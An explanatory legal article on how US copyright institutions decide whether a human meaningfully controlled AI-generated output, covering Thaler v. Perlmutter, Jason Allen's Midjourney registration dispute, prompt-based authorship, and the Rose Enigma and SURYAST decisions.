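# How institutions decide when a human meaningfully controlled an AI output

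## Why institutions ask who controlled a machine's output

A generative AI system is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt, which is usually a typed instruction. While preparing a report on the subject, the U.S. Copyright Office used one to generate a picture of a cat in a robe. The picture contained what the prompt asked for, along with many details it didn't mention. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* (2025), these included the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, the clothes under its robe, and an out-of-place human hand.

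How much a person contributed to an AI-generated picture helps determine who owns it, whom a publisher may credit as its maker, and who is responsible if it copies an illustrator's work. Different bodies decide these questions. Copyright registries decide whether a person wrote or drew enough of a work to claim it. Patent offices ask who thought of an invention when software helped. Data protection authorities ask whether anyone really reviewed an automated decision about a loan or a job, and safety regulators ask whether anyone could have stopped a system that was going wrong. Copyright law has dealt with machines and authors since at least 1884, and much of the vocabulary comes from it.

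### What registration is

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights in a work, including the rights to copy it and to make new works based on it. In the United States, an author gets copyright without applying, as soon as the work exists in some fixed form, such as a file or a canvas. To register the copyright, the claimant applies to the Copyright Office, which decides whether the work is something copyright can protect and whether the claim meets the law's other requirements. The Office then issues a certificate or refuses registration.

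A copyright registration certificate matters mostly in legal disputes. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026) describes its benefits. The owner of an American work generally cannot sue for infringement in federal court until the Copyright Office has registered the work or refused to. Some monetary remedies may depend on registering the work before the infringement began. A certificate can also serve as initial evidence that the copyright is valid, which leaves the other side to disprove it.

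A disappointed applicant can ask the Office to reconsider, then ask its Review Board, and then go to court. The court interprets the statute for itself, but it reviews a decision the Office based on what the applicant said at the time. In an infringement suit, the alleged copier has every reason to investigate how the work was made and can demand evidence. The Office has no such opponent when it examines an application, and has only the work, a form, and whatever the applicant chooses to explain.

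### Originality, and a photograph of Oscar Wilde

Copyright protects expression, meaning the particular words, shapes or sounds of a work, but not the ideas behind them. A painter may paint a cat in a robe but may not copy another painter's picture of one. Copyright doesn't protect facts either, so historians could reuse the facts in President Ford's memoirs, though not his descriptions of public figures.

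That last example comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), which also supplied the modern definition of originality. Rural, a small Kansas telephone company, refused to license its phone book listings to Feist, which published directories for larger areas. Feist copied them anyway, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers, but the Court ruled for Feist. Justice O'Connor wrote for the Court that a work is original if the author created it independently and it shows some minimal degree of creativity. This standard is low, and two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other's work both get a copyright. However, an alphabetical list of every subscriber in the area did not meet it, and the labour of collecting the names did not count towards originality.

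*Feist* also lets people own the copyright in a selection and arrangement of facts they did not create, if it is creative enough. This protection is thin, since a rival may use every fact as long as their work does not have the same selection and arrangement.

In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a photograph could have an author. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde in his New York studio in 1882, and he sued a lithographic company for copyright infringement after it sold or offered for sale 85,000 copies. The company argued that a photograph has no author because it mechanically reproduces whatever is in front of the lens. The Court ruled for Sarony because of what he had done before the exposure. He had posed Wilde to present graceful outlines, chosen and arranged the costume, draperies and accessories, arranged the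 light and shade, and evoked the expression on Wilde's face. The Court held that these choices made the picture Sarony's "original mental conception" in visible form, and made him its author.

The justices kept the holding narrow. They allowed that the company's description might be true of ordinary photographs, but decided nothing about those. They also required the facts of creation to be proved in court, because in 1884 an author secured copyright by depositing two copies and a title page, and no one examined originality beforehand. They quoted with approval an English judge who, in an 1883 case, had called the author of a photograph its "effective cause", the person who had put the sitters in position. In Sarony's studio, the same man controlled the details and caused the result. With an image generator, the person who causes the result may have decided very few of its details.

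### From a prompt and random noise to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. To build one, a developer takes a huge collection of captioned pictures and spoils each with random noise, the visual equivalent of static on an old television, in varying amounts:

noisy picture = (a × original picture) + (b × noise)

As b grows and a shrinks, the original disappears. A neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, uses the noisy picture and the caption to estimate the noise. The training program compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can estimate, for almost any caption, what to remove from a noisy picture to leave something that fits the words.

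Making a new picture runs the process backwards from pure static:

1. Software converts the prompt into a list of numbers that captures roughly what it describes.
2. A random number generator fills a grid with noise. The number that starts the generator is the seed.
3. The network estimates which part of the grid is noise, given the prompt, and the software removes a fraction of it. Many systems make this estimate twice, with and without the prompt, and exaggerate the difference so that the words pull harder.
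4. The software repeats the third step, often a few dozen times. Early passes tend to settle the layout and later ones the fur and the folds of cloth.
5. In many systems the grid is a compressed version of the image, and a last component expands it to full size.

The prompt therefore steers the estimates. An enormous number of pictures would satisfy a request for a cat in a robe, and the starting noise strongly influences which one the model produces. Changing the seed produces a different cat. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Generative AI Outputs* describes this randomness, in which the same prompt entered twice into the same model can give two different results. Some other generators build an image piece by piece, drawing each piece from a range of probabilities, so their results also vary.

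A user who keeps the seed, the model and every setting fixed will usually get the same picture again, so the variation is partly optional. But being able to repeat a result doesn't mean the user foresaw it, since nobody can tell from a seed what breed of cat will appear. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Copyright Office as saying that even expert researchers have limited ability to predict what a given model will do. Sarony, by contrast, could see Wilde's pose and the lighting before he took the photograph.

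### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, took the extreme case to court, a picture for which he claimed no human author. In May 2019 he applied to register the copyright in the image, called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the work was "Created autonomously by machine." The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, describes these facts in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

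The Office refused because no human had created the picture. Thaler asked it to reconsider twice. Each time he agreed that the image lacked traditional human authorship, but he argued that requiring it was unconstitutional and unsupported by the statute. He also argued that he should own the image under the "work made for hire" rule, which gives employers ownership of what their staff create. The Review Board turned him down in February 2022, noting among other things that he and the machine had no contract. A federal district court upheld the refusal in August 2023.

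On 18 March 2025 the appeals court did the same, basing its decision on the Copyright Act of 1976. The Act does not define "author", so Judge Millett, writing for the court, listed what its provisions assume about authors. They can own property, because copyright belongs to them as soon as the work exists. They have lifespans, because the term usually runs for the author's life plus 70 years. Their widows, widowers and children inherit certain rights. They sign transfers and have a nationality and a domicile. Joint authors intend to merge their contributions. Machines appear in the Act only as tools, with owners who maintain and repair them.

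She did not treat any single clue as a condition of authorship. Authors may be childless, and in the nineteenth century married women were authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights. Her argument rests on all the clues together. It is persuasive as a reading of the Act, because a provision about an author's widow makes little sense if the author is a machine.

The Copyright Office raised the question of computer authorship in 1966 and had written a human-origin rule into its manual by 1973. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 then concluded that a computer is an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, which does only what someone directs it to do, and how they direct it. The court inferred from this history that Congress had used "author" in a settled, human sense. The commission's final report appeared only in 1978, two years after the Act, but the court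 thought it reflected opinion at the time. The commission's view seems to be fair evidence of what Congress meant, but it no longer fits well with a system that chooses details its user didn't specify, such as the breed of a cat, and it gives little help in deciding what that user has contributed.

Thaler pointed out that companies can be authors of works made for hire. The court replied that an employer is "considered" the author under the Act, which is a legal way to pass on authorship that began with a human. The court also rejected the argument that the rule would discourage creation, because machines do not respond to economic incentives and people who create with AI can still seek copyright for themselves.

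The courts never ruled on the merits of Thaler's most promising argument, that he was the author himself because he had instructed and directed the AI. He first made this argument in the district court, where the judge would not consider it because it contradicted the record Thaler had built at the Copyright Office. His opening brief on appeal addressed that ruling in a single sentence, which the D.C. Circuit held was too little to preserve the argument. The court also did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author.

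In October 2025 he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyer, Ryan Abbott, argued that the Act does not require a human author, that the justices had already named originality as copyright's one indispensable condition, and that the Office's approach, applied consistently, would strip many photographs of protection. The Department of Justice had a good answer to the last point, which was that nobody in the photography cases had tried to register a work with the camera as its author.

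Thaler pointed out in his reply brief, as Crouch (2026) notes in *“Anonymous Work” and the AI Author Fight*, that the Copyright Act defines an anonymous work as one whose copies identify no "natural person" as author. Those words seem unnecessary if every author is a natural person. This is a real puzzle, but it probably doesn't defeat the court's reading, because the definition concerns the name on the copies, and an anonymous novel has a human author whose name is missing.

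The government first waived its right to respond to the petition in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, but the Supreme Court then asked it for a response, according to the docket on SCOTUSblog's case page. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Court refused the case without comment on 2 March 2026. Such a refusal leaves the lower ruling in place but does not endorse its reasoning. In 2023, the Court had refused Thaler's similar petition about patents.

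So an American applicant who names no human author cannot register the work, and the work has no copyright. The appeals court's decision binds only the federal courts below it, but the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states, had already held in 2011 that authors must be human.

The D.C. Circuit did not decide how much a human must contribute. It called disagreements about that "neither here nor there" because Thaler had claimed no contribution, and the government cited the narrowness of the case in urging the Supreme Court not to hear it. A commentary on Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* page predicted that the ruling would have little practical effect. That looks right, because most applicants can avoid Thaler's problem by putting their own names on the form, though they then face the harder inquiry into what they did. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*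 (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office reported registering hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, with each registration covering the human author's part. It also concluded that prompts alone do not give enough control with current technology, a position that the artist Jason Allen has challenged in a federal court in Colorado.

### What a yes is worth

A finding that a human controlled a machine's output can give a person a right such as copyright, free a company from a restriction, or make someone liable for damages. The same company might therefore have reason to emphasize its control over a system when applying for copyright and to minimize it when defending a claim for harm in court.

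| Institution | What it asks | What follows from a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright registry | Did a human being author the expression? | It registers the claim, for the human part |
| Court in an infringement suit | Has the claimant proved authorship of what the defendant copied? | The owner can obtain remedies |
| Court or registry under a computer-generated works law | Did this person cause or arrange the making of the work? | The law treats that person as the author |
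| Patent office | Did a human being conceive the invention? | That person can be the inventor on a patent |
| Data protection authority | Did someone able and willing to change the automated decision review it? | Special limits on fully automated decisions do not apply |
| AI safety regulator | Can people understand, monitor, correct and stop the system? | The system meets the human oversight duty |
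| Court in a liability case | Does the law attribute the AI agent's act to this person or company? | That party may have to honour the act or pay for the harm |

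## Whether a prompt gives control over the result

The U.S. Copyright Office explained its reasoning on prompts in its January 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The Office had first asked for public comments and received more than 10,000, about half of them on whether copyright can cover AI output. The vast majority of commenters agreed that copyright cannot cover material generated entirely by a machine. They disagreed about cases where a person guides the machine, which most users do by writing prompts.

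### The Office's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The author of a picture is the person who determines its expression.
2. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect.
3. The AI system turns those ideas into expression, and the user does not control how. The same prompt can produce widely different pictures.
4. So, with the technology generally available in January 2025, someone who supplies only prompts is not the author of the result.

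The first step restates the ordinary rule about authors. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the notice announcing the report, the U.S. Copyright Office requires a human author to have "determined sufficient expressive elements" of the output. The Office sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient" and decides case by case.

The second step is easy to accept for short prompts. An article in the National Law Review gives the example "draw an image of dolphins at a birthday party", which illustrators could carry out in many different ways. The step is harder to accept for long prompts. *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the Office's concession that highly detailed prompts "could contain the user's desired expressive elements". The Office's objection to long prompts therefore rests almost entirely on the third step, that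 the user still does not control what the system does with them.

The Office had several kinds of evidence for that step. According to Sidley's *Commercial Litigation and Disputes Update* (2025), it found that models do not consistently follow instructions, that they fill the gaps a prompt leaves, and that identical prompts give different outputs. In the Office's example of a cat in a robe, the machine chose the breed and the pose, and it also did not fully follow the prompt. TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* points out that the prompt asked for highly detailed wood and the picture has none. Sookman adds the Office's observation that some systems rewrite a user's prompt before processing it, which puts another step between the words and the picture. The Office also acknowledged, according to Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials*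 (2025), that fixing the seed makes outputs more consistent, but this did not change its conclusion.

The Copyright Office rejected some commenters' argument that a person who keeps revising a prompt until the picture is right must be its author. It said that effort doesn't count, since the Supreme Court rejected "sweat of the brow" as a basis for copyright when it ruled on Rural's phone book. It also said, in the Copyright Alliance's summary, that revising and resubmitting prompts amounts to "re-rolling the dice". The user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes each one. The Office also rejected a related theory that the law firm Schwabe describes as "authorship by adoption", under which picking the output closest to one's vision is enough. Choosing and arranging several outputs can still earn some protection.

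The fourth step depends on what the tools can do at the time. The Copyright Alliance notes that the Office considered future systems in which prompts closely control the expression and the machine does not fill in the gaps. For those systems, the Office wrote, "a different conclusion may be called for".

The economist Joshua Gans objects to the Office's approach. In *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, he argues that the human who causes an output is its author. He illustrated the essay with a generated picture of a Copyright Office official opening a can of worms, and admitted that he hadn't known what it would look like. On the Office's view, that admission means he isn't the picture's author, because he caused it to exist but didn't decide how it looks.

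### Commissioned artists and careful printers

The Office compares a prompt to instructions given to a hired artist, and relies on cases between people who ordered a work and people who made it. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), an advocacy group and a sculptor both claimed the copyright in a statue the group had commissioned. The Supreme Court wrote that the author is generally the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression". The Court left open whether the group was a joint author, so the case does not rule out authorship for everyone who gives instructions.

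Lower courts have denied authorship to people who gave fairly specific instructions. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's brief in the artist Jason Allen's lawsuit, describes two examples. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data. She wrote no code and knew no computer language, and the Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder supplied a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings. The Eleventh Circuit held that this did not make him their author.

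The Third Circuit reached the opposite result in *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991). Andrien took a series of maps he had assembled to a printing firm, which made a composite from them. He directed the work in specific detail, and the printers only had to transcribe what he gave them, without changing its substance. The court held that he could be the author even though others had physically made the map, as long as the process was "rote or mechanical transcription" and did not require intellectual modification.

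These cases differ in how much the other party had left to decide. Andrien's printers decided almost nothing that mattered to the map, while the programmers in *S.O.S.* had to work out all the code. An image generator that determines the breed of a cat is much closer to the programmers. But *Andrien* also shows that people can be authors of pictures they did not draw themselves. The government agrees in its brief that an author need not physically create the work.

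The comparison with hired artists has a weak point. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* says the Office treats a person who hires an artist as able to oversee, direct and understand the artist's contribution, which may lead to joint authorship. It criticizes the Office for not clearly explaining why a user with enough influence over the result can't also oversee and direct an AI system. One possible answer is that a painter can discuss a sketch and repaint one corner on request, whereas many image generators returned a whole new picture each time. That answer depends on the tool's limits, so it gets weaker as tools get better at taking corrections.

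### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Allen makes pictures with Midjourney, an image generator. In 2022 one of them, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won an art competition at the Colorado State Fair. The picture shows women in elaborate dresses on an opera stage, with a huge round window behind them.

In *Plaintiff's Complaint and Request for Declaratory Relief and Demand for Jury Trial*, Allen (2024) says he started with a mental image of women in Victorian dresses and space helmets. He typed a prompt, waited about a minute, and got a grid of four pictures. He spent 5 to 15 minutes working out which instructions had taken effect, then rephrased the prompt, often to stress something Midjourney had left out. He says he repeated this at least 624 times. At ten minutes of study and one minute of waiting per round, that comes to about 114 hours (624 × 11 minutes).

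He then chose a picture and used Midjourney's "variations" feature, which generated four more with a similar style and composition. He picked one, enlarged it, and edited it in Photoshop.

Allen applied to register the picture on 21 September 2022. He named himself as the sole author and did not mention AI, but the prize had made national news and the examiner knew about Midjourney. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the examiner asked for the exact prompts, and Allen refused to give them, offering a general description instead. His prompts had covered the overall subject, the type of scene, the genre, the tone, how lifelike the image should be, the use of colour, the composition, and the style or era. His side compared disclosing the wording to explaining a magic trick, which seems far less impressive once people know how it works. An artist may well want to keep a working method secret,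 but Allen withheld what might have been his best evidence.

The Office turned him down three times, and its reasons changed somewhat:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2022 | The examiner refused, writing that Allen "did not paint, sketch, color, or otherwise fix any of the deposit" |
| 24 January 2023 | Allen asked the Office to reconsider, arguing that AI is a tool like any other and that publicity had influenced the examiner |
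| 6 June 2023 | The Office refused again because he had no control over how Midjourney interpreted or responded to his prompts |
| 12 July 2023 | Allen made a second request |
| 5 September 2023 | The Review Board refused because the picture contained a substantial amount of AI-generated material that he would not disclaim |

The first reason is the weakest, since Andrien hadn't drawn his composite map either. The later reasons are stronger because they focus on control. To explain the number 624, the Board said it understood that Midjourney does not treat prompts as direct instructions, so users may need hundreds of attempts to get a picture they like. Throughout, the Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own additions if he excluded the generated image from his claim, but he refused.

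Allen sued in the federal district court in Colorado on 26 September 2024. He complained that copying had destroyed his ability to make money from the picture. One man in Australia had put the whole image into another artwork and written on Facebook that "no theft has occurred" because Allen had never owned it.

Both sides have asked the judge, William Martinez, to decide the case without a trial. Allen filed his motion on 25 August 2025, and the government filed its own on 16 January 2026. The Artificial Inventor Project listed no ruling in *Allen v Perlmutter* as of August 2026, and none had been found by early December.

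The judge must uphold the Office's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The government argues that if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back for the Office to reconsider and cannot order a registration.

### Owls, rabbits and a missing cake

Because the government did not have Allen's prompts, it had to show what prompts could do in general. It used Midjourney's documentation from the period and other people's prompts with the resulting pictures.

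Midjourney's documentation supports the U.S. Copyright Office's position fairly well. It recommends simple, short sentences and warns that Midjourney "does not understand grammar, sentence structure, or words like humans". A user who asks for a party with "no cake" will probably get a cake. The documentation also says that "anything you leave out will be randomized". Allen cites guides that give rather different advice, telling users to name specific elements, colours and styles and to refine the wording after each result. Both can be right, because more detail may bring the picture closer to what the user wants without guaranteeing that any particular detail appears.

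In one example, the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a pale green glaze) produced twelve different images. All showed a green ceramic pitcher in the shape of an owl, but the exact shape, the shade of green and the eye colour varied. A second prompt described a white bunny with low ears, a rainbow background, and a cute and happy mood. Several of the four resulting rabbits had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy. A longer prompt described an elderly woman with curly hair, as a hologram inside a Star Trek spaceship. The woman in the picture was not elderly, and the setting was generic science fiction.

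The owl prompt left out many details, which Midjourney filled in. That example is weak evidence about Allen's case, because his prompts were presumably longer than three words. The rabbit and hologram examples hurt his case more, because Midjourney failed to follow what the user had written. Still, a few examples can't establish how often that happened, or whether 624 rounds of correction would have fixed it.

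The argument from variation works like an experiment in which the prompt stays the same while the starting noise changes. The prompt did not fix any feature that differs between the resulting pictures. But the features that stay the same may not come from the prompt either. If all twelve owls had large round eyes, that might be because most owls in the training pictures have them. A user could better demonstrate control by changing one phrase and showing that only the matching detail changes. Nothing in the government's account suggests that Allen offered the Office a test like this.

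The government also argues that no prompt could be long enough, because a written description of a complex picture will always miss important elements, and Midjourney will randomize those. This is true, but it does not rule out authorship. People can be authors of works with some elements they did not choose, as when a street photographer does not choose the passers-by. Allen's authorship depends on whether the elements he did determine were particular enough and numerous enough to make him the author.

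### Cameras, accidents and effort

Allen's main comparison is to photography. A photographer may take hundreds of pictures and discard all but the one that fits the original idea, and Allen describes his prompts the same way. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), an article on the case, quotes his argument that courts have never refused photographers a copyright for lacking "sufficient control" over specific results.

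The U.S. Copyright Office replies that photographers own only what they contributed. *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013) concerned a photograph of a girl riding on her father's shoulders outside a church. The First Circuit found that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes, the things they carried, or the church against a bright blue sky. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, had explained that copyright protects photographs to the extent that they reflect the photographer's decisions about matters such as pose, background and lighting.

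This shows that photographers own less than Allen suggests. It does not explain why he should own nothing in the generated image, since he also made decisions about colour and composition. The explanation has to be that his decisions were less specific. Sarony put Oscar Wilde in one pose under one arrangement of light, whereas the words "soft lighting" fit many different pictures. It is hard to tell whether Allen's prompts were closer to Sarony's choices or to "soft lighting", because he never showed them to the Office.

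Allen also relies on the law's tolerance of accidents. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his motion, in which he calls unforeseen results "a cornerstone of copyrightable works and the creative process". His best authority is *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings made after old paintings. The Second Circuit remarked that a copyist might produce a variation by mistake, because of bad eyesight or a clap of thunder, and could then adopt it and own the copyright.

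The government answers that the remark was not necessary to the decision and that the mistake in the example came from the copyist's own hand. The second answer is persuasive. Allen brings up Jackson Pollock, whose drip paintings also involve chance, but Pollock chose the paint and moved his own arm, and chance affected where the paint landed. Midjourney's random noise is there before the user's words have any effect. Allen conceded in his motion that picking a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

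However, the government argues that the variation between Midjourney's pictures shows how much of the expression came from Midjourney, not that randomness rules out copyright. This position is sensible, and it makes the dispute one of degree. A little chance does not prevent copyright in a picture the artist otherwise controlled, but the government thinks chance and the model supplied all or nearly all of this one.

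Allen's argument about the low standard for originality is less successful. He points out that *Feist*, the phone book case, requires only a spark of creativity, and that his picture "literally won a state art competition". But the Office never said the picture was uncreative. *Feist* also requires that a work originate with the person claiming it, and the prize is evidence only of creativity, because the picture could have won even if Allen had merely found it.

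The argument from the 114 hours fails for a similar reason. In *Meshwerks*, Gorsuch wrote that even "intensive, skillful, and even creative labor" does not guarantee a copyright. The number of attempts may even weaken Allen's case, since someone with firm control over a tool would not normally need 624 attempts. A perfectionist with excellent control might also make hundreds of versions, but Allen himself describes a machine that kept leaving things out, and he compares it to a cameraman whom a frustrated director would replace.

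*Meshwerks* is slightly awkward for the government, though, because Gorsuch also wrote that courts should look "only at the final product, not the process", and the Office refused Allen over his process. Allen accuses it of trying to "police a creator's methods". Gorsuch's rule and the Office's refusal are compatible if they address separate questions. A court can judge whether a picture is creative by looking at it, but it can't see who made the creative decisions. Allen helps the government by observing that an examiner may be unable to tell AI-assisted art from any other kind. If so, the Office has to ask how the work was made.

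Allen and the government also disagree about the word "and" in the Office's manual, which tells examiners to ask whether the elements of authorship were "actually conceived and executed not by man but by a machine". Allen reads this as a test with two parts, so that a work fails only if a machine did both. He argues that he conceived the picture and that this is enough. The government says an author must both conceive and execute the expressive elements. Allen's reading fits the grammar better, but the elements in question are expression, such as the artistic content of a picture, so even on his reading he would have to show that he conceived more than the general scene. The manual is also only guidance, as he emphasizes elsewhere.

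He also relies on the Copyright Act's references to media "now known or later developed" and "the aid of a machine or device". His complaint replaces the words between those phrases with an ellipsis. The omitted words describe media "from which they can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". The machine is therefore one that people use to perceive or copy a work, such as a film projector, and the sentence doesn't determine who the author of a work is.

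Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting Allen on 3 September 2025. According to *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, Lee says this is the first federal court to review the Office's test for works made by prompting. He argues that the refusal conflicts with the Act and Supreme Court precedent, and dismisses copyright's long practice of accommodating "new methods for people to create". History supports him on tools, since *Sarony* extended copyright to photographs. The government agrees that authors may use any tool and says the Office has now registered thousands of works created using AI. But those registrations cover the human contributions, so they do not settle whether prompting is itself a way of creating, as Lee claims.

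Finally, Allen warns of a "black hole". In the disputes over commissioned works, a court that rejected the customer's claim could usually recognize the artist or programmer as the author. If neither Allen nor Midjourney is the author of this picture, nobody is. There is some precedent for this outcome. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), an artist had designed a wildflower garden and chosen the flowers, but the Seventh Circuit refused copyright because the garden owed its form to the forces of nature.

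### Counting what a prompt fixed

Allen's prompts are secret, so this example is invented, but its features come from his complaint and the government's brief. A user who wants a picture like his could write a short prompt, "women in Victorian dresses and space helmets singing opera on a stage", or a longer one that adds "in a grand theatre, with an audience watching, and a large round window showing the world outside".

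| Visible feature | Short prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The main figures are women | Fixed | Fixed |
| They wear Victorian dresses | Fixed | Fixed |
| They wear space helmets | Fixed | Fixed |
| They are singing opera on a stage | Fixed | Fixed |
| The building is a grand theatre | Open | Fixed |
| An audience is watching | Open | Fixed |
| A large round window shows the world outside | Open | Fixed |
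| Number and position of the singers | Open | Open |
| Cut and colour of each dress | Open | Open |
| Position and strength of the light | Open | Open |
| **Total fixed** | **4 of 10** | **7 of 10** |

The count assumes that the generator follows every instruction. If the audience does not appear, the longer prompt scores 6. An even longer prompt could specify three singers, a red dress on the left and a lamp above the stage, and score 10.

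A score of 10 would not mean that the user had determined the whole picture, because someone else could add the folds in the red dress or the expressions in the front row to the list, and the score would fall again. A list like this is useful for comparing two prompts but not for setting a pass mark, since the total depends on who writes the list.

A feature that counts as fixed can still be only an idea. Thousands of different drawings would satisfy "Victorian dresses," for example. In the Office's view, a prompt could fix all seven features in the longer version and still leave the expression to the machine. The last three rows are closer to what copyright protects, and they closely match the details that, according to the government, Allen never claimed to have specified. So a longer prompt helps a claimant mainly when it adds particulars, such as where each singer stands, rather than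 more subjects. The prompt itself might also be copyrightable as writing, but that copyright would cover the words and not the picture.

### Footnote 7

In footnote 7 of its brief, the U.S. Copyright Office limits its argument by stating that the case does not concern newer models, released in early 2025, that offer some ability to edit an image step by step in plain English. The Office adds that nothing in the record suggests Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th. At each stage he could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again.

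That last sentence is a little too strong, since the variations feature did carry a chosen picture's style and composition into the next four. But the distinction matters because the comparison with rolling dice assumes that each attempt starts afresh.

A user who can edit one feature at a time needs far fewer attempts than one who must regenerate the whole picture. If a user cares about ten features, and each has an independent one-in-two chance of coming out right in any new picture, the chance of getting all ten right is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A user who regenerates everything will therefore need an average of 1,024 pictures. If the user can instead change one feature and keep the others, the first picture will have about five features wrong and each will take about two attempts to correct, for a total of about 11 pictures. Real features are not independent, and real tools sometimes change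 things they should leave alone, but editing still lets the user build on earlier decisions.

Models that edit an image therefore weaken parts of the Office's third step. Each edit builds on the last picture instead of generating a new one at random. If the tool also follows instructions reliably, the rabbit with the wrong ears becomes a poor example, and the user can correct the ears anyway. Variation between runs also matters less, because a user working on one picture does not care what the same prompt would produce in another run.

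A machine that follows prompts more closely must still fill in whatever the prompt leaves out. A person who asks for a red dress and gets one has not decided how the cloth falls, and that choice would not become theirs even if the machine made it the same way every time. The Office could also rely on *S.O.S.* to argue that a customer who asks for fifty revisions is still a customer. But someone who makes fifty specific corrections, and can show that each one took effect, looks increasingly like Andrien directing the printer. The footnote leaves open where the Office would draw the line.

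These tools had been available for well over a year by December 2026, so the premise about "current generally available technology" needs checking again. A ruling on Allen's picture would only partly do that. If he loses, people who use newer tools can cite footnote 7 to argue that their case is different, and if he wins, they will have an even stronger claim than his, because he used a 2022 version of Midjourney that kept leaving out what he asked for.

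## What counts when people select, arrange and edit AI output

Many people do more than write prompts. They may give the generator their own drawing, pick the best of several results, arrange a series of pictures on a page, or edit one picture region by region. The U.S. Copyright Office treats these acts differently, so a person who does several of them to the same picture may own the copyright in only part of the result.

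| What the person does | How the Office treats it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies their own drawing or photograph | Protects whatever remains perceptible in the output | It registered *Rose Enigma* but refused *SURYAST* |
| Chooses one output from several | Gives no protection for the choice alone | It refused Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* |
| Arranges several outputs | Can protect the arrangement, but not the outputs | It registered *Zarya of the Dawn* in part |
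| Alters an output | Protects alterations that are creative enough | It registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* |

### Supplying a drawing or a photograph

To make *Rose Enigma*, the artist Kris Kashtanova drew a picture by hand and gave it to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with a prompt asking for a young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. Ladhani (2026) writes in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* that the result looks like an enhanced version of the drawing. The Office registered the work in 2023, but only for the "unaltered human pictorial authorship" that was clearly perceptible in the finished picture and separable from the rest. Kashtanova could therefore object if someone copied the drawing as it appears in that picture, but not if they copied only the lighting that Stable Diffusion added.

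The Office made this a general rule in its January 2025 report. If a person inputs their own copyrightable work and it remains perceptible in the output, that person is "the author of at least that portion of the output", as quoted by Pinsent Masons. The Office compares the scope of this protection to that of a derivative work, a new work based on an earlier one, such as a film of a novel. The AI user's copyright covers only what the user contributed, just as the filmmaker's covers only what the film adds to the novel.

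Part of the reason is that a drawing narrows what the generator can produce. According to the Copyright Alliance, the Office was persuaded that someone who starts from their own work can foresee a limited range of results, while someone who only writes prompts applies them to "an unknown starting point". This matches one common method, in which the generator starts from the drawing with some noise added instead of from pure noise, so much of the layout survives.

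The U.S. Copyright Office was less receptive to Ankit Sahni, an Indian lawyer who put his photograph of a sunset over a building into an AI painting app called RAGHAV. He also gave the app a copy of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a number that set how strongly to apply the painting's style. The app then generated *SURYAST*, which Sahni did not edit. According to the Office's *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023), the app uses neural style transfer. Its developers used 14 million images to train a neural network in image recognition, then trained it further to redraw the content of one picture in the style of another.

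Sahni applied in December 2021 and listed the app, RAGHAV, as his co-author. The Office refused in June 2022 because it could not separate his contribution from the app's. When he asked it to reconsider, the Office changed its reasoning. It said that the picture was a derivative work of his photograph and that everything new in the picture came from the app. Its Review Board agreed on 11 December 2023.

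Sahni argued that he was responsible for the sunset, the clouds, the outline of the building and the sky filling the upper two thirds of the picture. The Board replied that he did not control whether these elements appeared, where they went or what colours they had. It was probably right about the colours, but its point about placement is weaker. The app is designed to keep the content of the photograph, so the building is presumably where it is because Sahni photographed it there.

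The Board also answered that the photograph is a separate, earlier work. Sahni could register it by itself, but he could not count its features towards the new picture. Sahni compared the photograph to a painter's preliminary sketch. The Board's approach is normal for derivative works but hard to reconcile with *Rose Enigma*, since Kashtanova's drawing also existed before the AI picture.

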